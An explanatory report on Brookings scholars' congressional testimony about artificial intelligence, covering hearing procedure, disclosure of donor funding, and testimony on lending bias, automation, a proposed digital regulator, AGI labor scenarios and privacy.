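# Brookings scholars' congressional testimony on artificial intelligence

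## How testimony to Congress works and which Brookings scholars have given it on AI

The Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, is a public policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2019 its scholars have advised committees of the US Congress on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by testifying at hearings, where committees take evidence from outside experts and question them. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, has appeared most often. The economist Anton Korinek, Mark Muro, who studies regional economies, and Darrell West, a senior fellow at Turner Lee's center, have spoken about work and the economy. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has argued for a new regulator of digital companies.

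Brookings scholars testify on their own behalf. Brookings takes no positions on issues, and its policies give each scholar the final word on methods and conclusions. Witnesses often remind the committee of this. Muro (2026) began his *Written statement* to a Senate subcommittee by saying that his views were personal and did not reflect those of Brookings, its trustees or its other scholars.

### From the invitation to the hearing record

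A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, sets the subject and date of a hearing and invites the witnesses. The minority party usually gets witnesses too, after its staff negotiate over the list. Under a House rule from 1971, if most of the minority party's members on a committee ask before the hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day of it. This gives them recourse if the chair refuses to invite the people they want, though members rarely invoke the rule, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

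A minority witness is one invited by the party that does not control the committee. The label doesn't indicate the witness's own party or how many experts share the witness's view. Turner Lee was the only minority witness at two hearings of a House Oversight subcommittee, both while Republicans held the House. The other three witnesses listed for the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) were from the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute. At *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the other two were the president of a technology trade association and the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation. Republicans also chose the subjects of both hearings, and the 2024 title suggests that this choice can make much of the argument.

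A witness prepares a full written statement and a brief oral summary of it. House committees often want the written statement 24 to 48 hours before the hearing. Staff use that time to summarize it and draft questions for each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). In September 2025 Representative Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chair, swore in the three witnesses, told them that members had read their written statements, and gave them five minutes each to speak. A yellow light signaled that four minutes had passed, and a red light signaled the end. Most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, though some do so by tradition.

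Each committee member may then question each witness for five minutes. Some committees call on members by seniority and others by order of arrival. Members can also send written questions afterwards, as Representative Shontel Brown, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did to Turner Lee in 2025.

The hearing record is the official published transcript. House rules require any transcript to be verbatim or close to it, and speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typing errors. Committees may add written statements, charts and answers to follow-up questions. They usually publish the result, though no rule strictly requires it. The printed volume may not include everything. The one for September 2025 has the five-minute oral statements but refers readers to an online House repository for the written statements, which contain most of what the witnesses submitted.

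Korinek appeared at one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed-door meetings that a group of senators held in 2023 to learn about AI outside the committee system. *Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Korinek, 2023) addresses Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, whereas a committee witness would address the chair and ranking member. Brookings lists the statement under "Testimony" on its website, although no committee took it. The public can read the statement, but there is no hearing record of the senators' questions or his answers.

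### Who pays, and what witnesses must disclose

Brookings is a tax-exempt nonprofit funded mainly by gifts and grants. Its operating revenue was $105.9 million in the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Contributions, grants and contracts made up $78.2 million of that, about 74 percent, and most of the rest was investment return. Its funders are individuals, foundations, companies and governments. Brookings has published a list of donors since 1983. Some individuals and foundations give anonymously, but Brookings does not let corporations or governments do so.

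Several of the donors build and sell AI. For the same year, Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon as giving $500,000 to $999,999, Meta $250,000 to $499,999, and Microsoft $100,000 to $249,999. A later Brookings list (2026), covering July to December 2025, shows Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, giving $500,000 to $999,999 each. The three gifts in the earlier list total between $0.85 million and $1.75 million, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the year's contributions. That is a small share of the institution's income. It could be a much larger share of one research center's budget, but we can't calculate that from these ranges.

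Brookings compiled the later list to comply with a House rule known as Truth in Testimony. The rule applies to witnesses from outside government, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out its current terms. Along with the written testimony, a witness must supply:

- a curriculum vitae;
- the amount and source of any federal grant or contract, and of any payment from a foreign government, that relates to the hearing's subject and that the witness, or an organization the witness represents, received in the past 36 months;
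- any role as a fiduciary, such as director, officer or advisor, of an organization with an interest in the subject.

The House added the last item in January 2021, according to the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2021). It could cover an outside position such as the RapidSOS advisory board seat listed on Tom Wheeler's Brookings profile page, if the company had a stake in the hearing.

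The general House form does not require witnesses to disclose corporate donations to their employers, though the House Armed Services Committee asks about money from weapons makers. A Brookings scholar who testifies on AI therefore has no duty under the general rule to tell the committee about gifts from Amazon or Meta, which members can find only by looking up the donor lists. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* recommends that the House require this disclosure. The Senate had no equivalent disclosure rule when the article was published.

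Even the disclosure of government money depends largely on whom a witness "represents". *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined the forms of witnesses before three House committees from 2016 to 2018. Brookings scholars had testified to the Foreign Affairs Committee seven times. Each time, they linked to Brookings' donor lists and declared that they were giving personal views, and in all but one case they answered "yes" to the question about foreign money "out of an abundance of caution". POGO objected that a witness who testifies as an individual does not have to itemize the employer's funding, yet keeps the prestige of the employer's name. It added that donor lists in broad bands would not meet the rule even if it applied, because witnesses must report amounts.

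Testifying in a personal capacity is common well beyond Brookings. Responsible Statecraft counted 137 think tank witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021, 90 of whom had testified this way. Axios' *First look* (2021) described a resolution by Representative Jim Banks, a Republican, that would have made witnesses list their think tank's foreign government donors whether or not they spoke for it. As of 2025, the disclosure rule still covered only organizations that witnesses represent.

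Brookings responds that its donors do not get a say. It told POGO that it had worked out the wording on the forms with the House Rules Committee, that no single donor supplied more than 5 percent of its funding, and that foreign governments supplied less than 10 percent. Its policies bar staff from lobbying and from promoting a donor's interests, and its *Donor guidelines* require internal review of every funding source and its terms.

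To some extent the two sides are arguing about different things. Brookings' rules are meant to stop donors from dictating findings. Its critics mostly want members of Congress to know about the funding and judge for themselves, and not all of them presume that it corrupts. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, holds that naming a think tank's funders does not in itself call its independence into question. Both investigations dealt with foreign policy hearings. Neither examined testimony on AI or reported a donor changing what a Brookings witness said. The gap in disclosure is real, but the suspicion that technology companies' money has influenced the AI testimony remains unproven. Funding could also affect which subjects a think tank can afford to study, and a ban on interfering with findings would do little about that.

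### The appearances

Turner Lee made five of the nine appearances below. The May 2025 entry comes from Brookings' annual report. Muro's hearing took place on March 3, 2026, the date on his written statement. Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026) dates it a year too early. A dash means the inviting party is unknown.

| Date | Scholar | Body | Subject | Inviting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
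| June 2019 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Financial Services Committee | Bias in lending algorithms | — |
| September 2020 | Darrell West | House Budget Committee | Automation of jobs | — |
| November 1, 2023 | Anton Korinek | Senate AI Insight Forum (not a hearing) | AI and the workforce | Bipartisan group of four senators |
| November 2023 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Energy and Commerce Committee | AI, communications and privacy | — |
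| March 21, 2024 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Oversight subcommittee | President Biden's AI executive order | Democrats (minority) |
| May 2025 | John Villasenor, nonresident senior fellow | House Judiciary subcommittee | Trade secrets and AI competition | — |
| September 17, 2025 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Oversight subcommittee | The future of AI | Democrats (minority) |
| September 18, 2025 | Nicol Turner Lee | House Financial Services Committee | AI in finance | — |
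| March 3, 2026 | Mark Muro | Senate Commerce subcommittee | AI adoption and help for workers | — |

### How to tell whether lawmakers used the testimony

An appearance shows only that someone wanted the witness to testify. Four kinds of evidence can show that lawmakers used the testimony, and the weakest is a question at the hearing. A question shows that a member or the member's staff found something worth raising, but staff may have drafted it days earlier, and its purpose may not be to learn anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* points out that questioning also lets a committee build a public record to support later action. Brown sent her written questions to Turner Lee, a witness her own side had invited.

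A quotation in a committee document is better evidence, because someone chose the passage and the committee put its name to the document, but it matters what is quoted. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI published a report that cites articles by former Brookings fellows, one on the workers in poorer countries who label training data and another on how government agencies should report their use of AI. Brookings presents the citations as a sign of its impact and notes that Turner Lee took part in the task force's listening sessions. The citations show that the report's drafters used Brookings research, but they are not evidence about testimony, since the cited works are articles and a listening session is not a hearing.

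A provision in a bill that matches what a witness asked for ranks higher still. An enacted law with the same provision ranks highest, because most bills never become law and this one shows that Congress has adopted the idea and given it legal force. The ranking measures how far a proposal advanced, and is a much less reliable guide to who started it.

One reason is that legislators' plans may shape the testimony, rather than the other way around. Davis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, observes that committees can arrange their witnesses so that the testimony conveys what the committee already intends. A member who has already drafted a bill may well invite an expert known to favor it, and the testimony would then match the bill without having influenced it.

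Another reason is that witnesses seldom propose things nobody else has proposed. Muro asked senators to support regional development for AI, and acknowledged that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had all advocated something similar. He also asked them to expand a pilot program, already running, that gives researchers access to computing power. If Congress did either, his statement would be one of many possible causes, and probably not the largest. More specific evidence would help, such as a sponsor who credits the witness or a draft bill whose wording changed after the hearing to follow the written testimony.

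It is just as unreliable to infer that a witness persuaded no one because no bill followed. The party with fewer votes on the committee invites the minority witness, and that party generally cannot move a bill through the committee alone. Such a witness may still have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

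## 2019–2020: Biased lending algorithms and the automation of jobs

Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and 2020, so Democratic chairs chose the hearing subjects. On June 26, 2019, Turner Lee testified about discrimination in lending at the first hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. West testified about jobs to the House Budget Committee by video on September 10, 2020, six months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

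### Algorithmic bias and its causes

*Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019) defines an algorithm as biased when its outcomes are "systematically less favorable" to one group and no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. Turner Lee had developed this definition with two co-authors for a recent Brookings paper. It doesn't require intent, so it covers what lawyers call disparate impact, which is unequal harm to a protected group from a rule or system that looks neutral.

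The first of the three causes she gave was historical prejudice. A model that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices behind them. Her example was an Amazon recruiting tool. Amazon's engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and compared applicants with an engineering staff that was also mostly male. The software learned to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's" and graduates of women's colleges. The engineers removed these penalties but couldn't be sure that the software wouldn't favor men in some other way, and Amazon had abandoned the tool by late 2018.

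Another cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a website shows a Black user advertisements for high-interest credit cards, and she clicks on one. The system treats the click as a sign of interest and shows her more of these ads. It never shows her a cheaper card that she could get and might prefer, so it never collects the data that would correct it.

The third cause is unrepresentative data. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, published tests of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs correctly classified 99 percent of white men. One misclassified more than 20 percent of darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified 34 percent. Turner Lee blamed the shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training photos. She also wrote that the programs' error rates were under 1 percent "overall", which must be a slip. With an error rate of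 34 percent for darker-skinned women, the overall rate could be that low only if these women made up less than 3 percent of the test photos. The figures describe the products at the time, and IBM and Microsoft promised improvements after the tests. Having too much data about a group can also harm it. Police mug-shot databases hold a disproportionate number of African Americans, which gives face recognition software more chances to match them falsely.

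Turner Lee explained that a lender's model could discriminate without knowing anyone's race by using proxies, factors such as a zip code that stand in for a protected trait. Suppose a lender has 100 Black and 100 white applicants from two zip codes. Eighty of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants live in the first, and the rest live in the second. After training on past loans, the model denies 30 percent of applicants from the first zip code and 10 percent from the second, whatever their race. It therefore denies 26 of the Black applicants and only 14 of the white ones.

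Deleting the zip code may not help, because facts that seem unrelated to race can reveal it when combined. Douglas Merrill, the chief executive of the lending software company ZestFinance, gave an example at the same hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A used-car lender's model associated high-mileage cars with riskier loans and borrowers from one state with slightly lower risk. Neither signal raised legal concerns by itself, but together they predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be denied.

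### What the mortgage figures can show

Turner Lee wrote that in 2017 lenders denied home loans to 19.3 percent of African American applicants and 7.9 percent of white applicants. African American applicants were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be denied. If everyone else was approved, they were 0.88 times as likely as white applicants to be approved. The same gap of 11.4 percentage points looks much larger when denial rates are compared than when approval rates are.

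The figures show a less favorable outcome, at least for one year, but neither ratio shows bias by her definition. Lenders may have had relevant reasons for some of the denials, such as applicants' incomes, debts or credit records, which the figures don't include. Differences in these factors can result from past discrimination, and her definition leaves open whether they would then still justify a denial. The rates also appear to cover the whole market, including loans that human officers decided, so they can't isolate the effect of algorithms.

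Comparing false rejections, meaning denials of people who would have repaid, would test her definition more closely because it holds the relevant difference, repayment, constant across groups. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested limits on gaps in false rejections between groups to the task force in February 2020, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021). He also thought that simply forbidding models to use race was a mistake, since models can use so many proxies for it. His test is hard to apply because a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Lenders could get the missing data by lending to some applicants at random, but they rarely do.

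Turner Lee did not footnote the two denial rates in her statement, though she cited sources for the banking and home value figures around them. Her rate for African Americans agrees with the 19 percent that another witness, the attorney Bari Williams, gave in February 2020 for conventional loans, which no government agency insures. If Turner Lee's rates come from the same data, they do not describe all home loans. The passage needs care anyway, because it also puts the African American share of Pennsylvania's population at 44 percent, roughly Philadelphia's share.

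Bill Foster, the task force's chair, cited more direct evidence about lending algorithms. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had found that algorithmic mortgage lenders discriminated against borrowers, though 40 percent less than lenders who met them face to face. Turner Lee welcomed this finding but said that companies still needed to audit their algorithms.

### How much Turner Lee left to companies

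In one of the four recommendations in her written statement, Turner Lee asked Congress to modernize civil rights law, starting by clarifying how statutes such as the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 apply online. Congress wrote most of these laws before the internet existed. She did not say which provisions needed new wording or how courts should treat proxies.

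Her second recommendation was that companies developing an algorithm first write a bias impact statement, assessing the algorithm's purpose, process and likely unfair effects. They would then audit its decisions regularly and involve people more in decisions about credit. She described the statement as a "self-regulatory tool" and suggested that Congress reward good practice, perhaps with a "gold seal of approval".

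Turner Lee also favored regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under lighter rules for a limited time, and safe harbors, which specify activities that do not break the rules. Arizona and the United Kingdom already had sandboxes for financial firms. One of her suggested safe harbors would protect companies that collect sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. Lenders can't easily check their models for racial bias without recording race, but they may fear legal trouble if they do record it.

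Finally, she recommended that technology companies hire and keep more diverse staff, who might notice problems that others miss. African Americans and Hispanics together held under 6 percent of jobs in programming, data science and similar occupations.

She raised the possibility of binding rules only in her request about civil rights law, and even there she wrote that Congress must decide what role, "if any", it wanted in holding companies accountable. Her examples of self-regulation were not very reassuring either. She wrote that Facebook had "immediately" stopped letting advertisers exclude ethnic groups, but according to the headline of a 2017 ProPublica article in her footnotes, Facebook was "still" letting housing advertisers do this. She also cited the federal housing department's March 2019 lawsuit against the company.

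Foster asked to what extent the law should require audits. Turner Lee called audits necessary and described companies that were already doing them, but did not ask for a mandate. Merrill did ask for one, saying "we must have an audit requirement". His company sold software for explaining lending models and stood to gain from such a rule. He also thought regulators already had the powers they needed.

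Turner Lee left sandboxes out of her five-minute statement, although Brookings' *Perspectives on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists all four recommendations as part of that statement. French Hill, the task force's senior Republican, raised sandboxes himself and said he supported them. There is little sign that the committee used her testimony in the following months. The House Financial Services Committee (2019) cited the June hearing as a whole in a document for a December 2019 hearing, without naming her. She testified on AI in finance again in 2025, this time before the full committee.

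Another Brookings fellow, Makada Henry-Nickie, testified to the task force on February 12, 2020, an appearance not included in the table above. She saw more promise in the technology. She said the lender Upstart had used machine learning and unconventional data to approve nearly 30 percent more loans, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found no evidence of unfair disparities. Foster entered a critical report, *Educational Redlining*, into the record, along with Upstart's reply. Henry-Nickie also cited the Berkeley study's finding that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers 0.053 percentage points more interest, or about $106 a year on a $200,000 loan. Barry Loudermilk, a Republican member, asked how anyone could know that a 19 percent denial rate for Black borrowers was wrong. She replied that it was difficult to say without looking at the algorithms.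 She wanted Congress to strengthen consumer financial protection because technical fixes alone would not remove the bias.

### West's plan for workers

West (2020), in *Statement of Darrell M. West, Ph.D*, listed five possible effects of AI on work:

- job loss, as firms automate routine entry-level and mid-level tasks;
- job dislocation, as positions move to the coasts and a few inland cities;
- job redefinition, as AI takes over tasks that people do now;
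- job mismatch, when workers lack the skills for new jobs in fields such as data analytics;
- job churn, as people move from company to company.

He did not estimate the size of any of them. He also did not estimate the effects on the federal budget, which he said would take sophisticated modeling. That was an awkward gap at a Budget Committee hearing, where Steve Womack, the senior Republican, complained that the committee should have been writing a budget instead of discussing AI.

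West made several proposals to help people who change jobs often. Many Americans get health insurance and retirement benefits from full-time jobs, so frequent moves can interrupt both. Portable benefits stay with a worker who changes jobs, and West quoted a proposal that would make online platforms contribute to them for gig workers. He also wanted employers to let staff keep company retirement contributions sooner. Under a two-year waiting period, someone who changes jobs every 18 months never keeps any of those contributions.

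West proposed lifelong learning accounts that workers could spend on online courses, certificates or retraining. An employer would pay in a set amount, the worker could add to it, and the worker would keep the account after changing jobs or moving to another state. He compared the accounts to individual retirement accounts and to 529 plans, the state-run college savings plans. He gave no contribution rate and did not say whether the government would add anything. Because employers would contribute only while a person had a job, people with the least steady work, who may need retraining most, would probably save the least.

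West's regional proposal came from research by Muro and others at Brookings. Five cities (Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego) had produced more than 90 percent of the growth in the country's innovation industries from 2005 to 2017. West recommended regional innovation districts, which would be partnerships between government and business in inland cities, with tax benefits, lighter regulation, training money and infrastructure. Chris Jacobs, a Republican from New York, asked for a success story. West named Louisville, the home city of the committee's chair, John Yarmuth, and said Brookings was advising some of the organizations there, but he gave no results for the district. Muro presented his own regional proposals to the Senate in 2026.

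On competition, West mostly relayed other people's ideas. He described complaints that large internet platforms treated smaller businesses unfairly, and Representative David Cicilline's call to separate selling goods online from setting the marketplace's rules. West did not say which antitrust laws, if any, Congress should change.

### Taxes, and a disagreement about where technology is heading

West took his tax argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that the effective tax rate was 5 percent on investment in equipment and about 28.5 percent on labor. If each tax is treated as a simple surcharge, a worker who costs a firm $50,000 a year before tax costs $64,250 after tax, while a machine that does the same task for $55,000 before tax costs $57,750. The firm therefore saves $6,500 a year by automating. At these rates, a machine can cost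 22 percent more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax.

West suggested closing business tax loopholes or bringing back a minimum tax on large companies, chiefly to protect federal revenue as the economy shifted toward technology firms that pay little tax. Acemoglu, who was on the same panel, said that the United States suffers from "excessive automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much (House Budget Committee hearing record, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce*, 2021). He thought better choices could change this, and he wanted to tax labor and capital more equally, reconsider the dominance of the largest technology companies, and fund research into technology that makes workers more productive.

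West and Acemoglu used the same tax figures but disagreed about how to respond to automation. West treated its spread as largely given and asked how to help people adapt. Acemoglu told the committee that a better safety net would not be enough, because an economy that displaced many workers and then supported them would not be healthy.

Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, was more hopeful than either. West expected job losses to accelerate, but Athey said that AI was spreading gradually, one use at a time, and could make services such as education and medicine cheaper and easier to get. She agreed with West that workers would need to retrain more often, but emphasized finding out which training works. She was helping Rhode Island use data to evaluate its programs and advise workers. West's accounts would give people money for courses but would not necessarily help them find out which courses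 lead to jobs.

Members of both parties resisted the tax argument. Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, said that taxing automation would not save jobs and could leave the country further behind China. Bill Flores, a Republican, warned against government trying to adjust the mix of capital and labor, because it moves much more slowly than the economy. Acemoglu acknowledged that some economists want to tax capital very lightly or not at all. When another Democrat, Joseph Morelle, asked what could replace payroll taxes if jobs disappeared, West mentioned taxes on financial transactions and digital services but said he was not sure what the new taxes should be.

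### What the committee's staff used

In November 2020, the House Budget Committee's Democratic staff drew on all four witnesses in a report, *With Smart Federal Policies and Investments, Artificial Intelligence Can Transform Our Economy*. They quoted West near the beginning on AI as a transformative technology and ended by quoting him on the consequences of delay. They credited him with the case for portable benefits, and credited him and the other witnesses with the emphasis on training. They also wrote that he wanted the federal government to take "a leading role" in funding new policies. That goes a little beyond his testimony, in which he called for more investment by both the public and private sectors.

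The staff credited the tax argument to Acemoglu and used his figures. They also used Athey's forecast that widespread unemployment was unlikely, and recommendations on research, immigration and computer chips from the fourth witness, Jason Matheny of Georgetown University. Of West's more specific proposals for workers, the report included only portable benefits. It left out his learning accounts and innovation districts. The staff noted that the committee's Democrats had not reviewed or approved the document.

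Congress passed neither a federal learning account nor a general portable benefits law in the next five years. In July 2025 it let people spend 529 savings on many certificate and licensing programs, which covers part of what West wanted but involves no employer contributions. In 2022 it created a 15 percent minimum tax on very large corporations. The idea of a corporate minimum tax was not new when West raised it, since the country had one for decades before repealing it in 2017.

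## 2023–2024: Privacy, scenarios for workers and the Biden executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Congress soon spent much more time on AI. Republicans ran the House from January 2023 and Democrats ran the Senate, so any major AI law needed support from both parties. During these two years, Wheeler, Korinek and Turner Lee urged Congress to act. President Biden acted first, issuing an AI executive order in 2023, and Turner Lee later defended it before a Republican-led subcommittee.

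### Wheeler's digital agency

Wheeler argued for a new regulator in articles and interviews. His known committee testimony as a Brookings fellow is about internet access, not AI. In *Preserving an open internet for consumers, small businesses, and free speech*, Wheeler (2019) defended net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In *Revitalizing America's infrastructure and economy*, Wheeler (2021) supported more federal help for broadband.

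In April 2023 he argued in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* that Congress had written the relevant laws for an industrial economy. The main statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, dates from 1914. The regulators of communications, securities and consumer finance could each handle AI in their own fields, but he did not think their separate decisions would add up to a national policy. He wanted a single agency, staffed by well-paid experts, to oversee both AI services and the big digital platforms. It would work in three steps:

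- assess the risk of each kind of AI, since a video game needs less oversight than a system that affects national security;
- bring industry experts together with its own to write a code of conduct for that risk, and decide whether the result is good enough;
- check whether companies follow the code, and penalize those that don't.

Wheeler's agency would set obligations in advance for every company whose AI posed a given risk. An antitrust suit, by contrast, accuses particular companies of harming competition, usually after they have done it, and can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge didn't rule against the company until August 2024. The agency could also deal with invasions of privacy or the spread of misinformation, which can happen even in a competitive market. Wheeler still thought existing law could handle scams and job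 discrimination that use AI, if regulators made the effort.

Wheeler was wary of licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to senators on May 16, 2023. In *The three challenges of AI regulation*, published by Brookings, he compared federal licensing to a moat protecting companies that already hold licenses, because newcomers would need the licensing authority's approval before they could compete. The codes of conduct he proposed carry some of the same risk, because the largest companies can spare the most experts to help write them and may favor rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

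Two Democratic senators, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 18, two days after Altman's testimony. Mitchell (2023) reported in *Wheeler presses for new oversight structure on AI as senators offer bill* that it would create a federal agency that could write and enforce rules on AI. The agency's broader job, according to the Belfer Center's *The Blueprint for a New Government Agency*, was to regulate digital platforms, protect consumers and promote competition. Wheeler welcomed the bill's flexible, risk-based approach, which was close to his own. The main difference was that the bill provided for a standing council of technologists and other experts to propose codes, while Wheeler wanted the agency to convene industry experts to draft them for each problem as it arose. The bill never reached a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January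 2025.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw no need for such an agency. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2024) noted that the United States had never had a "Federal Computer Commission" and had relied on existing laws and agencies instead. He counted 436 federal departments with 2.2 million civilian workers, many of them already looking into AI. Wheeler disagreed. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a May 2024 interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), he said existing agencies lacked the right culture, structure and staff. An agency can have many employees but few who understand AI, so Thierer's figures don't settle the disagreement. But a new agency would have to compete with technology companies for the same experts, which is presumably why Wheeler wanted to pay them well.

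### Korinek's scenarios for workers

On November 1, 2023, Korinek took part in the AI Insight Forum on the workforce, a closed meeting rather than a hearing. He signed his statement as a University of Virginia economist and the economics lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and did not list a Brookings affiliation.

In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek (2023) testified that developers had been using about four times as much computing power each year to train the leading AI systems. Together with better algorithms, this had increased effective computing power about tenfold a year for a decade. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000. Korinek expected the trends to last at least several years but said nobody knew what abilities would result, so he asked senators to plan for three scenarios. Two involve artificial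 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches all human cognitive abilities.

| Scenario | Assumed timing | Effect on wages | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | No AGI; AI develops like the steam engine or electricity | Higher productivity can raise them | Education, and rules against harms such as excessive surveillance at work |
| Baseline | AGI in 20 years, around 2043 | They fall for nearly all work once robots are also good enough | Income that doesn't depend on work |
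| Aggressive | AGI within 5 years, by late 2028 | They fall first for white-collar workers, and later for manual workers as robots catch up | The same, with far less time to prepare |

He gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent. These minimums add up to only 30 percent, so they don't show which one he thought most likely.

Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and an AI system can do the same work for $5. Korinek argued that employers would then have little reason to pay an accountant much more than $5. The accountant might still find work, but not at the old wage. He allowed for two exceptions: jobs that customers prefer a person to do, and jobs that society reserves for people, perhaps to keep control of AI. But he doubted that these would create enough demand to hold up wages overall.

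Korinek agreed with many economists that new jobs had always appeared after earlier machines destroyed old ones, but he thought this depended on people having abilities that machines lacked. New jobs combine existing human abilities in new ways, so a machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

He warned that in either AGI scenario, keeping today's institutions would probably lead to mass impoverishment. Possible remedies included a universal basic income (UBI), which would pay everyone regularly, and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the economy's wealth. He proposed starting with a "seed UBI", a token payment that would put the payment system in place and grow automatically if AI displaced many workers. He did not want a large basic income yet, because existing programs reach people in need at lower cost. A seed UBI is a fairly cheap way to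 prepare for an uncertain future, though Congress would have to agree in advance on what triggers the increases and who pays for them.

His two formal recommendations were more modest. He proposed that a commission of AI experts and economists examine how well the safety net and tax system would cope in each scenario, and that Congress give the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services 12 months to draft an operational plan for reforming both. The retraining accounts West proposed in 2020 would be most useful in the historical scenario, where there are still new jobs to train for.

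Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, also spoke at the forum. Afterwards, in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, he listed his objections to the other speakers without naming them. He objected to the idea that AGI could arrive within five years, quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. Atkinson also argued that automation creates jobs because it lowers costs and prices, which leads people to buy more. This is a good argument in the historical scenario, but it doesn't address Korinek's point that machines could eventually do the new jobs too. Their disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI will become that capable.

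Atkinson also denied that the tax code favors machines over workers, a claim Acemoglu had made to the House Budget Committee in 2020. Companies deduct wages immediately, Atkinson wrote, but must spread the cost of equipment over several years. That was only partly right in 2023, when companies could deduct 80 percent of the cost of most new equipment in the first year.

Acemoglu (2023), who was also at the forum, thought the government could still change the technology's direction. He told the senators that generative AI was unusually well suited to making tools that help workers, but that the industry was concentrating on automation and surveillance. On that path he expected more inequality, slow wage growth and probably disappointing productivity. Korinek also favored steering AI toward shared prosperity, but he put far more weight on what to do if AI replaced workers anyway, a case in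 which tools that make workers more productive would do little to help them.

By December 2026, AI's abilities fit the aggressive scenario best. AI systems often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They can't yet do all cognitive work, and Korinek's five years run until November 2028, but the comparison with warp drives looks less apt than when it was made. The labor market still looks more like the historical scenario, since businesses are adopting AI gradually. That is weak evidence against Korinek, because he expected a "honeymoon period" in which AI would help workers and displace few of them, and he said it could end abruptly.

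The four senators who ran the forums published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. They took up Korinek's concern, asking Senate committees to examine how increasingly capable general-purpose AI might displace workers and to develop a policy response. They also supported retraining but adopted neither of his recommendations, calling for no commission, no 12-month plan from the two departments and no basic income of any size.

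### Turner Lee on privacy and broadband

On November 14, 2023, Turner Lee testified to the communications subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Her subject was AI in communications networks, but her most developed argument was for a national privacy law. Turner Lee described three risks, taken from the economist Catherine Tucker, that remain even if hackers never steal any data:

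- companies may keep data for longer than people expect, after their wishes about privacy have changed;
- companies may use data for a new purpose, as when researchers found that liking "curly fries" on Facebook was correlated with a high IQ, something an employer might want to know;
- data about one person may expose another, as when a genetic test reveals a relative's risk of disease.

The last two are hard to address by asking for consent, because people can't easily judge what a company will infer from a harmless fact, and nobody asks the relative. Turner Lee wanted federal rules on collecting, using and sharing personal data. She argued that the mix of state laws left companies uncertain and gave people different protection depending on where they lived.

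She also suggested that Congress require the creators and users of AI to disclose when it helps make important decisions about people's lives. The disclosures could resemble the Energy Star ratings on household appliances. This was a tougher position than in 2019, when she had left most such measures to companies. AI would be harder to rate than a refrigerator, however, because electricity use is a single number, while an AI system can be accurate overall and still treat one group badly.

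On communications, Turner Lee wrote that AI could manage traffic on 5G and cable networks and help people use government services. She worried that places where few people are online produce so little data that an AI system might overlook their needs and steer investment elsewhere. As of May 2023, 8.3 million US homes and businesses lacked high-speed broadband. Her reasoning is plausible, but she gave no example of an algorithm diverting broadband from a community.

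Witnesses at the hearing disagreed about using AI to check the broadband maps that were helping the government distribute $42.5 billion. Internet providers supplied much of the data behind the maps. Courtney Lang, a vice president at the technology trade group ITI, suggested training a model on past data to identify buildings that the maps had probably marked correctly as having adequate service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* (2023). Turner Lee replied that there might not be enough data, especially in rural areas, and urged restraint in using AI for such important government decisions.

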